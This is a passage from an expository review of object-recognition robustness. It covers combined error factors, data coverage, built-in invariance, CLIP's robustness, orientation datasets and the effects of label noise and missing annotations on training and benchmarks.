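Lighting was the hardest factor for all eleven networks that Bordes and colleagues tested, but in ImageNet, brighter and darker pictures were among the easier ones. This is probably because the range of lighting differs between the two sets. Designers of a rendered test choose how dark to make a scene, but people seldom keep photographs that are too dark to make out, and ImageNet includes only pictures in which most workers could see the object. No factor has a fixed severity, because a designer can make almost any of them come out worst by choosing extreme enough settings.

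The rolling and turning columns show this within a single factor. Objects on a street or a shelf often turn about their vertical axis but rarely tip over, and tipping them lowered accuracy much more than turning them did.

Accuracy on ImageNet did not significantly predict accuracy on these renderings. For example, one ViT-B scored 84.3% on ImageNet and a Swin transformer 83.6%, but the Swin did better on every rendered factor. Eleven networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In ImageNet-X, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, partly because both scores come from the same pictures.

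### When factors combine

Two factors can do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. If a network recognised 90% of small objects and 90% of dark ones, and the two difficulties were independent, it should recognise about 81% of objects that are both, but the real figure can be far lower. Leclerc and colleagues found that their network recognised an orange very reliably at twice the normal size, but failed at that size against one well-lit mountain scene. Averaging the results over backgrounds or over sizes would have hidden this failure.

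One factor can also be mistaken for another. Hoiem and colleagues found that the largest objects were often harder to detect than medium ones, mainly because they extended beyond the frame or were photographed from an unusual angle. Attributing these errors to size would be misleading, because shrinking the picture would not restore the missing part of a cut-off object.

A factor that usually causes errors sometimes appears to help. One detector scored 10 points on unobstructed dining tables and 35 on slightly obstructed ones. Most dining tables in photographs have plates or chairs in front of them, so unobstructed tables were unusual in the detector's training pictures.

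It is also impossible to divide the errors neatly between factors when some pictures have more than one problem. Suppose a network fails on 10 pictures that are only dark, 10 in which the object is only small, and 10 with both problems, either of which is enough to cause failure. Better lighting alone would fix 10 pictures, as would larger objects alone, but both together would fix all 30. An engineer who fixed the lighting first would credit lighting with 10 pictures and size with 20, while one who fixed size first would get the reverse.

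Bolya and colleagues found the same effect in the analysis tool supplied with COCO, which corrects one kind of error after another. Background errors looked dominant because the tool corrected them almost last, and they looked much less important when corrected earlier. Correcting each kind separately avoids this bias, but the gains then don't add up to a perfect score. In one test of object outlines, Mask R-CNN scored 58.1 out of 100. Removing all false detections would have added 15.9 points, and removing the penalty for all missed objects would have added 17.8, for a total of 91.8. The last 8.2 points appear only when both corrections are made together.

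Ordinary photo collections are too small to measure error rates for most combinations of these factors. Annotators marked the object as blocked in 219 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and marked 515 as dark. If the two occurred independently, only about two pictures would have both. Measuring an error rate of about a third to within 5 percentage points takes around 340 pictures, and finding that many with both factors would require a collection of about 7.5 million pictures.

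Rendering can supply every combination of animal and surroundings. Another of Bordes and colleagues' datasets places 70 animals in 64 surroundings. They trained a ResNet-50 on some of the surroundings and tested it on the others. The results got worse when they added all the surroundings to the training set for only a few of the animals. The network may have learned to associate the added surroundings with those few animals, as with cows and grass.

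### Why the ranking changes with the pictures

Bolya and colleagues compared closely related detectors on four datasets and found that the main kind of error varied by dataset. On PASCAL VOC, it was mistaking background for objects. On Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects, it was failing to detect objects. On LVIS, which has more than 1,200 mostly rare classes, it was assigning the wrong class. COCO had a mixture of errors.

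Part of the difference came from the annotation. The detector seemed to make fewer background errors on datasets whose objects were labelled more completely, which suggests that many of these "errors" were real objects that nobody had labelled. In COCO, bad annotations explained 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and 30 of its 100 most confident position errors.

The choice of test pictures can also hide or exaggerate progress. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of systems that describe pictures in words. All of them recognised objects well in COCO photographs, so a test on COCO alone would have shown little difference between older and newer systems. On a second set, CSB, the systems from before multimodal large language models made significantly more recognition errors, although these became less common over time.

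How often a factor appears can depend on where people take the photographs, even for the same kinds of object. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) applied the ImageNet-X method to Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 54 countries. Annotators marked texture as a factor in 10.2% of the pictures from low-income homes but only 2.0% of those from high-income homes. If a network made errors on such pictures twice as often as on others, they would account for about 19% of its errors in the low-income group and 4% in the high-income group.

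Texture, occlusion and darkness were the factors most strongly linked to the networks' extra errors in low-income homes, where CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 25.7% lower than in high-income homes. Gustafson and colleagues found that image resolution and the number of training pictures per class explained very little of the variation in accuracy. Doubtful labels may explain some of the errors, since annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels in the whole collection.

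A network trained to rely less on texture had a top-5 accuracy only 0.8% higher on the whole collection, but 4.1% higher on the low-income pictures that annotators had marked as having an unusual texture.

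## How does a small training set make these failures worse, and does more data cure them?

A small training set leaves out many of the conditions in which a system will have to work. Suppose a classifier must recognise cows under four variations each of lighting, scale, viewpoint, occlusion and background. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A hundred photographs can show at most 100 of them, less than a tenth.

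A small training set may contain no examples of a rare condition. If 1% of photographs of cows have fog in them, the chance that a hundred random ones have none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. It takes 299 photographs to have a 95% chance of at least one with fog. An ImageNet class has up to 1,300 pictures, so it would have up to about 13 with fog. Covering combinations of conditions takes far more data. If fog and darkness each occur in 1% of pictures, independently of each other, a set of 1,300 has an 88% chance of containing no picture with both.

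Small training sets also produce spurious correlations by chance. Suppose a network can compute 10,000 independent yes-or-no features unrelated to the animal in the picture, such as whether the top left corner is bright, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. In a set of five cats and five dogs, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels exactly, so about ten of them will. The network can then label every training picture correctly using a feature that is useless on new pictures. With 20 pictures, the chance that even one feature matches is only about 1%.

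### Combinations missing from the training set

A network doesn't need an example of every combination if it learns to handle each factor separately. The five factors have only 20 levels in total, and a hundred random photographs will almost certainly include all 20. They will also include nearly all of the 160 possible pairs of levels, such as dark and small. The network's success on a new combination then depends on whether it has learned how darkness changes the appearance of cows in general or only of large cows seen from the side.

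Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this for viewpoint in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They asked whether a network trained on one car only from the front, and on another only from the side, could recognise the first car from the side. They rendered 15,000 street scenes showing five models of car from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations. They kept five combinations for testing, chosen so that each car and each range of angle appeared once, and trained networks on some or all of the other 20. Every training set had the same number of pictures, so those with more combinations had fewer pictures of each.

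With the number of training images fixed, networks trained on more combinations did much better on combinations they had never trained on. They did slightly worse on the familiar ones, which were more varied and had fewer examples each. The result was the same for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and for handwritten digits in different sizes and positions. Madan and colleagues also checked that the improvement did not come just from training angles being closer to the test angles.

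The networks had to identify both the car and the viewpoint. Those that learned the two tasks with separate weights did far better on new combinations of car and viewpoint than those that shared weights between the tasks. On familiar combinations, sharing weights worked as well or slightly better, so testing only on those would have favoured the design that did worse on new ones.

Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the units of the networks' last convolutional layer. They scaled each unit's output to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it for each combination of car and angle. If a unit's average output is a for the car it responds to most and b for the other cars, its selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b). Its invariance is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest outputs for that car across the angles. If a unit's output averages 0.8 for one car, ranging from 0.7 to 0.9 across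 the angles, and averages 0.2 for the others, its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.8. A unit that outputs 1 for the car seen from the front and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so it can't help the network recognise the car from the side.

The researchers combined the two numbers by taking the square root of their product, which gives 0.69 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Networks with higher scores tended to do better on new combinations. This correlation fits the idea that such units make the success possible, but does not prove it.

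The experiment used only rigid objects and at most nine classes. Every class and every viewpoint appeared equally often in training, and this balance may matter. In the experiment by Bordes and colleagues with 70 rendered animals, results got worse when only a few of the animals appeared in all the surroundings.

### Where a network's tolerance comes from

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that a convolutional network's tolerance of shifts came mostly from training, even though convolution itself turns a shifted pattern into a shifted output. They compared ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with a vision transformer, each before and after training on ImageNet. Both networks turn a picture into a list of numbers. They measured how far that list moves when the picture is changed, relative to the distance between the lists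 for two unrelated pictures. If the lists for unrelated pictures are 0.8 apart and the lists for a picture and its shifted copy are 0.2 apart, the invariance is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.75.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in brightness and colour. The transformer ended up slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network. Training did not change the average invariance to zooming, and it reduced invariance to rotation, presumably because people rarely tilt their cameras.

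Bouchacourt and colleagues then looked for the changes that best made one picture of a class resemble another. Training had made the networks more invariant to most of these changes. For 78% of classes, the best change was one of appearance, such as colour or brightness, rather than geometry. The networks had apparently learned to ignore the differences that their training pictures contained. The study shows that training mattered more than the choice between these two designs, but it used only ImageNet for training, so it doesn't show how other pictures would have changed the result.

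### Why built-in invariance saves examples

A system that already has an invariance should need fewer training examples than one that has to learn it. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013) proposed this as a general principle and proved it for one simple case. Suppose an object fills 20 by 20 pixels and can appear anywhere in a picture of 100 by 100. The number of examples a linear classifier needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. With one weight per pixel, the classifier has 10,000 weights for the whole picture but only 400 if the object is first moved to a fixed position, so it needs about a twenty-fifth as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of about r², where r is the width of the picture divided by the width of the object.

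The proof covers only shifts and linear classifiers, and it assumes that removing the effect of position leaves all other information intact. It describes how the number of examples needed grows, not how many photographs a developer should take. The extension to scale, viewpoint and posture is a conjecture. To support it, Anselmi and colleagues rendered 3D models of cars and aeroplanes and sorted the pictures with a nearest-neighbour classifier. When they had removed all differences in position, size, lighting and orientation, the classifier did well with one training picture per class. They could remove these differences because they had made the pictures themselves. A real system would first have to work out each object's position and orientation.

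In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) calculated the exact saving in data for another method, which predicts a value for a new case by comparing it with the training examples. If the right answer stays the same under a fixed number of changes, building in that invariance multiplies the effective number of training examples by that number. For instance, an aerial photograph of a tree can be turned to four orientations and mirrored in each, giving eight equally valid versions. Building in all eight makes 100 labelled photographs as useful as 800 would be without the invariance.

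Invariance to a continuous change, such as rotation by any angle, can bring a further gain because it removes one of the dimensions along which pictures vary. In this theory, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−s/(s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smoothly the right answer varies. If s is 4, reducing the avoidable error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples when d is 4, but only about 24 times as many when d is 3.

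The gain may be smaller with few examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that it can approach the full number of changes as the training set grows. The results also assume that the change never affects the right answer. This is true of mirroring a picture of a tree, but not of mirroring a "b", which becomes a "d".

For several causes of recognition errors, nobody can build in an exact invariance, because the image lacks part of the information. For objects that turn to show another side, Anselmi and colleagues derive only an approximate invariance. It holds only within a class of similar objects, such as faces, where a system can use how other faces look when they turn.

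### What augmentation and pretraining supply

Data augmentation supplies some of the missing examples. If software could produce all four levels of lighting and all four levels of scale from any photograph, the hundred photographs of cows would only have to cover the 64 combinations of the other three factors. On average they would show about 51 of them, or 79%, compared with 9% coverage without augmentation. But cropping, mirroring or brightening a photograph cannot show the side of the cow that was hidden from the camera.

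Bouchacourt and colleagues measured how much the standard augmentation, random resized cropping, contributes. Without augmentation, ResNet-18 scored 63.5% on ImageNet, and with random crops it scored 70.1%. Random shifts alone achieved 69.1%, even though the network was convolutional. The settings matter, too. When most of the crops were very small, accuracy was only 63.7%, about the same as without augmentation. Even with the standard settings, about 12% of the classes did worse than without cropping, some by as much as 22 points. (Augmentation that helps with one factor can also make another factor's error ratio worse, as in ImageNet-X.)

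A network pretrained on a large collection of pictures has already learned general features, so it needs only a few labelled examples for a new task. *Every9D-22M*, the 2026 collection of everyday objects, was built with this approach. It started with about 1,000 objects whose orientation people had marked by hand. DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, then found similar objects in other videos, which differed widely in distance, lighting and clutter. Software matched the 3D shape and visual features of each new object to those of a labelled one and copied the orientation across. People checked every result and accepted 74.9% of the videos, which gave labels for 114,000 objects.

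With so few labels, the choice of which objects to label mattered. In a trial on 20 categories with ten objects each, the researchers labelled one object in ten. When they picked these at random within groups that DINOv3 had formed, 76.1% of the copied orientations were within 30 degrees of the truth, compared with 83.0% when they picked the most typical object in each group. An earlier method that was given the true categories reached 82.2%. The trial used whole videos that often showed almost every side of an object, so the task was easier than learning from a few single photographs.

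### More pictures of the same kind

A developer who can't list the missing conditions may collect more pictures instead. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how this affects accuracy when conditions change, in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbour to transformers, and tested each one on pictures from the same source as the training set and on pictures that differed in some way, such as foggy versions of CIFAR-10, satellite images from later years, or camera-trap photos of animals in new places.

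In most cases, a model's score on the first test predicted its score on the second almost perfectly, and the plotted scores fell close to a line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.990 for artificial fog on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 for ImageNetV2, a set of new test pictures that other researchers had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

The line is straight only on a stretched scale, where going from 98% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. The scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Suppose a change of conditions lowers every model by 0.4 on this scale. A model with 76% accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.31, which corresponds to 62%. A model with 90% accuracy falls from 1.28 to 0.88, which corresponds to 81%. The more accurate model loses 9 percentage points, while the less accurate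 one loses 14.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Models trained on smaller samples scored lower on both tests, and their scores stayed on the same line. A small training set therefore makes failures under new conditions worse, and more pictures of the same kind reduce them. But the extra pictures help no more than any other improvement that raises ordinary accuracy by the same amount. This may be why extra pictures from familiar camera-trap locations improved Beery and colleagues' results so little at new ones.

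Accuracy on familiar data is sometimes a poor guide to accuracy on new data. On slides of breast tissue, models that scored 95% for familiar hospitals scored between 50%, the same as guessing, and 95% for a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The relationship was also weak for some kinds of artificial noise and for camera-trap models trained from scratch, where R² was 0.54. Wrong labels in the training set can also break the relationship.

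### Training sets that lift a model above the line

To tell whether a method does more than raise ordinary accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness. It is the model's accuracy on the changed test minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁),

where a₁ is the accuracy on the ordinary test, a₂ is the accuracy on the changed test, and β is the line. In the example above, the line predicts 62% for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 76%. If that model actually scores 66%, its effective robustness is 4 points. The measure compares a model with others of the same accuracy, so weak models don't look robust merely because they are weak, as they can when researchers compare error ratios.

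A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues tested networks on short videos, counting only the frame in each video on which the network did worst. Networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. These networks were above the line only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a₂ that a method causes.

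In tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between photographs. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a new test beyond what its standard ImageNet accuracy predicts. Only training on more varied pictures improved it on several natural tests, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection gained 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures, more than 200 times as many as in the usual ImageNet training set, scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy. These networks also differed in design, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the data, but they do show that a larger training set doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement.

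### Why CLIP lost less accuracy

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. Because CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its smaller drop: the number of training pictures, where they came from, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's loss function, which rewards it for matching each picture with its own caption.

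To test the effect of text, they found the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network to match these pictures with their text and another to predict their ordinary labels. Both networks were close to the same line, far below CLIP. Starting with the text half of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

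They then did the reverse, keeping a more varied set of pictures and removing most of the text. They used YFCC-15M, which contains nearly 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. One network first learned from the pictures alone, by recognising altered copies of the same picture. It then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The table compares its top-1 accuracy, in per cent, with that of a CLIP model trained on the whole set.

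| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average of the changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and captions (CLIP) | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures, then labels found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet. Loss functions like CLIP's gave little or no benefit when the training pictures came from ImageNet. Changing the prompts could raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. To judge the effect of the number of pictures, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that networks trained on random samples of a training set stay on the line. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from a more varied choice of pictures, and that text had helped indirectly by making it possible to use pictures that nobody had sorted into classes.

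The experiments support the claim about text better than the claim about variety. The researchers replaced one source of pictures with another but did not measure how varied each was, and ImageNet and YFCC-15M differ in other ways too. They also did not have the training data for OpenAI's CLIP, and their own networks were far less accurate than CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. But results on CounterAnimal, the test of animals on unusual backgrounds, also suggest that the choice of training data matters, since better-filtered data reduced the loss of accuracy and more data alone did not.

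### Learned invariance or familiar tests?

A model trained on pictures from the web may do well on a test because it has already trained on similar pictures. ImageNet-C tested networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs on conditions that were unfamiliar to them. But the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* easily found examples of the kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web.

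They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to be common anywhere. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. A third cuts it into displaced strips with shifted colours, like a faulty screen. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, paste unrelated pictures over it as stickers, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. As in ImageNet-C, each distortion has five strengths.

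The evidence that these pictures are less familiar is reasonable but incomplete. The new test is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of the distance between two collections, based on features that a network extracts. The researchers also note that models find the new test harder, but this is weaker evidence because a familiar kind of picture, such as a very dark one, can still be hard. They also set the strongest level of each distortion at a point where either people or a standard transformer did no better than chance.

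They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions to check that the distorted pictures still held enough information. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Displaced strips | 69.8 | 96.8 |
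| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the original errors were therefore failures of learning. The table also shows how much familiarity can inflate a score, since accuracy on vertical lines rose by 42 points without any evidence that the model handled distortions better in general. If pictures like these became common on the web, later models would probably do well on the test for the same reason.

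Familiarity can't explain all the progress, though. Without such fine-tuning, the best of the 58 vision models tested did about as well as the best person on the mosaics, displaced strips and vertical lines, and much better on the other three distortions. People, who saw each picture only briefly, still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The distortions were also hard for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading vision-language models of 2024.

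The models succeeded in a different way from people. On a scale where 1 means that two observers make mistakes on exactly the same pictures and 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, models and people scored between 0 and 0.4. The researchers think it very likely that the models used the background, among other cues. Such a model can cope with a distortion that leaves the background readable, but it might still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

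### Many pictures from few angles

A large dataset can still be narrow, as datasets for estimating an object's orientation show. ImageNet3D has about 86,000 pictures in 200 categories, but *Every9D-22M* shows that most of its viewpoints are close to eye level, where people usually hold a camera. HANDAL, a dataset of objects a robot might pick up, has about 308,000 pictures and covers the upper half of the sphere of viewpoints evenly, but it contains only 212 objects in 17 categories. Every9D-22M has objects in hundreds of categories, seen from nearly all directions.

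The researchers trained the same kind of model on each set. The table gives the percentage of test pictures for which the estimated orientation was within 30 degrees of the recorded one. Random guessing would score a little under 1%.

| Training set | Tested on ImageNet3D | Tested on HANDAL | Tested on Every9D-22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet3D | 58.6 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| HANDAL | 3.4 | 64.7 | 4.6 |
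| Every9D-22M | 30.9 | 15.3 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet3D and Every9D-22M | 59.1 | 12.2 | 33.7 |

HANDAL has more than three times as many pictures as ImageNet3D, but a model trained on it did poorly on almost all other data. HANDAL has evenly spread viewpoints but few objects, while ImageNet3D has many categories but few viewpoints, and in neither case did the strength make up for the weakness. Some of the drop in scores may have other causes, such as different conventions about which side of an object is its front. Objects that look the same from several sides explain only part of the drop. When the scoring allowed for symmetry, the model trained on ImageNet3D still scored 64.2% on its own test and only 10.0% on HANDAL.

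OrientAnythingV2, a general model from 2026 whose training data included ImageNet3D, had the same weakness. It scored 55.7% on ImageNet3D and 2.1% on HANDAL. Much of its success on ImageNet3D depended on the usual camera angles, so a developer who looked only at that test would overestimate how well the model judges orientation. Assuming that an object is upright and at eye level usually works for ordinary photographs but not for a spanner lying in a toolbox.

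Adding Every9D-22M to the ImageNet3D training data raised the score on HANDAL from 4.2% to 12.2%. It also slightly improved the score on ImageNet3D, so training on a wider range of viewpoints did not make the model worse on ordinary ones. But the model still got most of HANDAL wrong, even though the training videos showed objects from almost every side.

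## What do wrong labels do to training and to testing?

Adding pictures to a training set helps less if many of their labels are wrong. In training, a wrong label pushes the network's weights towards a wrong answer. In testing, it turns a right answer into a recorded error, and sometimes a wrong answer into a recorded success. The term for wrong or missing labels is label noise, and it has several forms:

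- Random noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong, whatever the picture shows. An annotator's slips of the mouse come close to this.
- Class-dependent noise affects some classes more than others. Annotators may label a fifth of the wolves "dog" but get every zebra right.
- Image-dependent noise varies with the picture itself. Annotators may label wolves correctly in the open and mislabel those half hidden by trees.
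- Missing boxes occur in data for detectors. If an annotator leaves an object unmarked, training treats it as background.

### What random noise costs in examples

Random label noise is the easiest kind to analyse. In the standard model, by Angluin and Laird, every example starts with a correct label, and a random process then corrupts some labels independently of one another. With two classes, corrupting a label flips it to the other class, and η is the share of labels flipped.

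Suppose two rules disagree on n training pictures, and one of them is right about all n. With clean labels, the right rule matches n labels and the wrong rule none. With noise, the right rule matches about (1 − η)n and the wrong rule ηn, so the lead shrinks from n to (1 − 2η)n. Chance typically shifts this lead by up to about √n. For the lead to stay equally large compared with chance, n has to grow by a factor of about

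1/(1 − 2η)².

With 10% label noise, the factor is about 1.6. With 20%, it is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so 1,000 pictures with noisy labels are worth roughly 360 with clean labels. With 40%, it is 25, and with 50%, the labels contain no information.

The same factor appears in formal results. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), a number of examples proportional to d·log(1/δ)/ε is enough for learning without noise. Here ε is the error rate the developer will accept, δ is the accepted risk of missing that target, and d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. Noise at rate η divides that number by (1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no method can avoid this factor in general, even on a quantum computer. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) adds that the developer need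 not know the noise rate beforehand, because the training data can supply a usable upper limit.

### Tolerance and memorisation

Neural networks can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled digit, they added 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. About ten of those 100 labels were right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 were correct. The network still scored 91% on correctly labelled test digits. With ten random labels for every correct one, a larger network scored 85% on CIFAR-10, and with five, another network reached a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ImageNet.

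Training can still work with 100 random labels for every correct one, because the random errors largely cancel out. For a picture of a 7, the random labels include about ten of each digit, and the correct label brings the count for "7" to about 11. Averaged over many pictures, this small excess moves the model towards answering "7".

Noisier labels require a much larger training set to reach the same accuracy. With ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90%. With 50 random labels per correct one, it needed about 10,000. Counting the randomly labelled digits, the training set grew 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. The share of reliable labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of about 4.6. The square of that factor is about 21.5, so the square law roughly fits this ten-class case too.

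Such tolerance also has theoretical support. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that with unlimited data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if random noise affects less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, because at that point each wrong label is as common as the right one.

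Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can fit training pictures whose labels are completely random. Such a network reproduces all the training labels but does no better than chance on new pictures, because it has only memorised the labels. A network trained on an ordinary dataset might memorise the wrong labels in the same way.

The two results are compatible, partly because the experiments added noise in different ways. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, so more noise left fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct example and added noisy ones. They concluded that losing correct examples does more harm than adding mislabelled ones.

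Their design may also have made memorisation harder. Each image of a digit appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, so no network could fit every label. To check this, they trained a network on 2,500 correctly labelled images and gave each noisy label a separate image. The results were almost identical, but MNIST is a far easier task than recognising objects in photographs.

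Rolnick and colleagues also tried class-dependent noise, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and the wrong labels favouring digits that networks easily confuse. Accuracy stayed close to that under random noise until one wrong label became almost as common as the right one. The chance of an error did not depend on the individual picture in any of these tests. If annotators call most half-hidden wolves "dog", the errors no longer cancel out, and collecting more pictures labelled the same way will only reinforce the mistake.

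### When memorised labels do harm

Rolnick and colleagues tested networks only on pictures of the same kind as the training set, so they may have missed harm from memorising wrong labels that appears only when conditions change. If a picture of a sheep is labelled "cow", a network can fit that label only by using something other than the sheep, such as a post in one corner. One such detail rarely affects how the network labels other pictures. But a network that has memorised thousands of wrong labels depends on many irrelevant details, and its answers may change when those details do.

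Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested this with satellite images of 30 kinds of place or object. They built a training set in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, then corrupted labels with 50% probability. They trained more than 400 versions of common convolutional networks on this set, varying their widths and training settings, and measured each network's accuracy on familiar images and on a test set without the artificial link between region and label.

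Networks that are more accurate on familiar images are usually also more accurate on changed ones, and this was true here when the labels were clean. But among networks that had fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to have lower accuracy on changed ones. A developer who chose from these networks by their score on familiar images would have picked one of the worst for new conditions.

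When training stopped before a network had fitted every wrong label, the relationship was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels. Early stopping may not be the only reason, because this group also included narrower networks and networks with stronger limits on their weights.

In a simpler simulation, only one of 300 features was relevant and 20% of the labels were wrong. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on data that resembled the training data but fell on data that differed from it. A larger set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them, and the model used more of the irrelevant features to fit them.

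These experiments show that memorised noise can do this kind of damage, but not how often it does. A noise level of 50% is far higher than in most carefully collected datasets. The reversal on real images also required a spurious correlation with the region. Sanyal and colleagues saw the same pattern with coloured digits, where the two accuracies rose together at low noise levels and moved in opposite directions only at higher ones.

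### Wrong labels among the hard pictures

A training set can have a low noise rate overall but a high one for one kind of picture. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images show a partly hidden object, and the only wrong labels in the set are on six of those 20. The noise rate is 0.6% overall but 30% among the examples of occlusion. With two classes and random flips, the formula gives a factor of 1/0.4², or 6.25, so the 20 pictures are worth only about three correctly labelled ones. If the six errors had been spread at random across the whole set, the chance that at least one fell on an occluded object would have been about 11%.

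If the same six errors were in a test set, a perfect system would score 70% on occluded objects and 99.4% overall. A developer might then spend months trying to improve how the system handles occlusion when only the labels are wrong.

Label errors tend to cluster in the pictures that are hard for networks, because these are often hard for annotators too. In ImageNet-X, the original labels were least accurate for the factors on which networks did worst. Similarly, in detection data, annotators most often overlook objects that are small, partly hidden or in a crowd.

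### Objects that nobody boxed

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known datasets to measure how many objects the original annotators had missed. For each class, three people in turn put a point on every object they could find. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then named the object in each box. The share of people who chose a class became the label's confidence. The project paid for 5,000 hours of work.

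The number of labelled objects rose by 60% on KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, and by 40% on the COCO validation images, from 36,781 to 51,487. It rose by only 8.6% on PASCAL VOC and 5.1% on Cityscapes. Penquitt and colleagues report that most of the added objects were small, occluded or densely packed. Their detailed counts confirm the pattern for small objects but do not separate occluded objects from visible ones.

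Some of the added objects had been left without individual labels on purpose. KITTI's creators left objects unlabelled in areas they marked as "don't care" regions, and COCO's annotators could draw one box around a whole group of objects. The new labels give each object its own box, which is why the COCO images now have 2,039 labelled carrots instead of 371.

The size of the problem therefore depends on what counts as an error. A box is missing if the object's new box has almost no overlap with any original one (an IoU of at most 0.1). It is misplaced if the highest IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. The lenient count includes objects of any size if at least half of the votes agree on the class. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% agreement on the class. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original number of objects.

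| Dataset | Missing, lenient | Missing, strict | Misplaced, lenient | Misplaced, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Wrong class names were much rarer, at 2.6% or less even in the lenient count. Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of label errors, which is true in the lenient count. In the strict count, which covers large, clear objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones on every dataset except Cityscapes.

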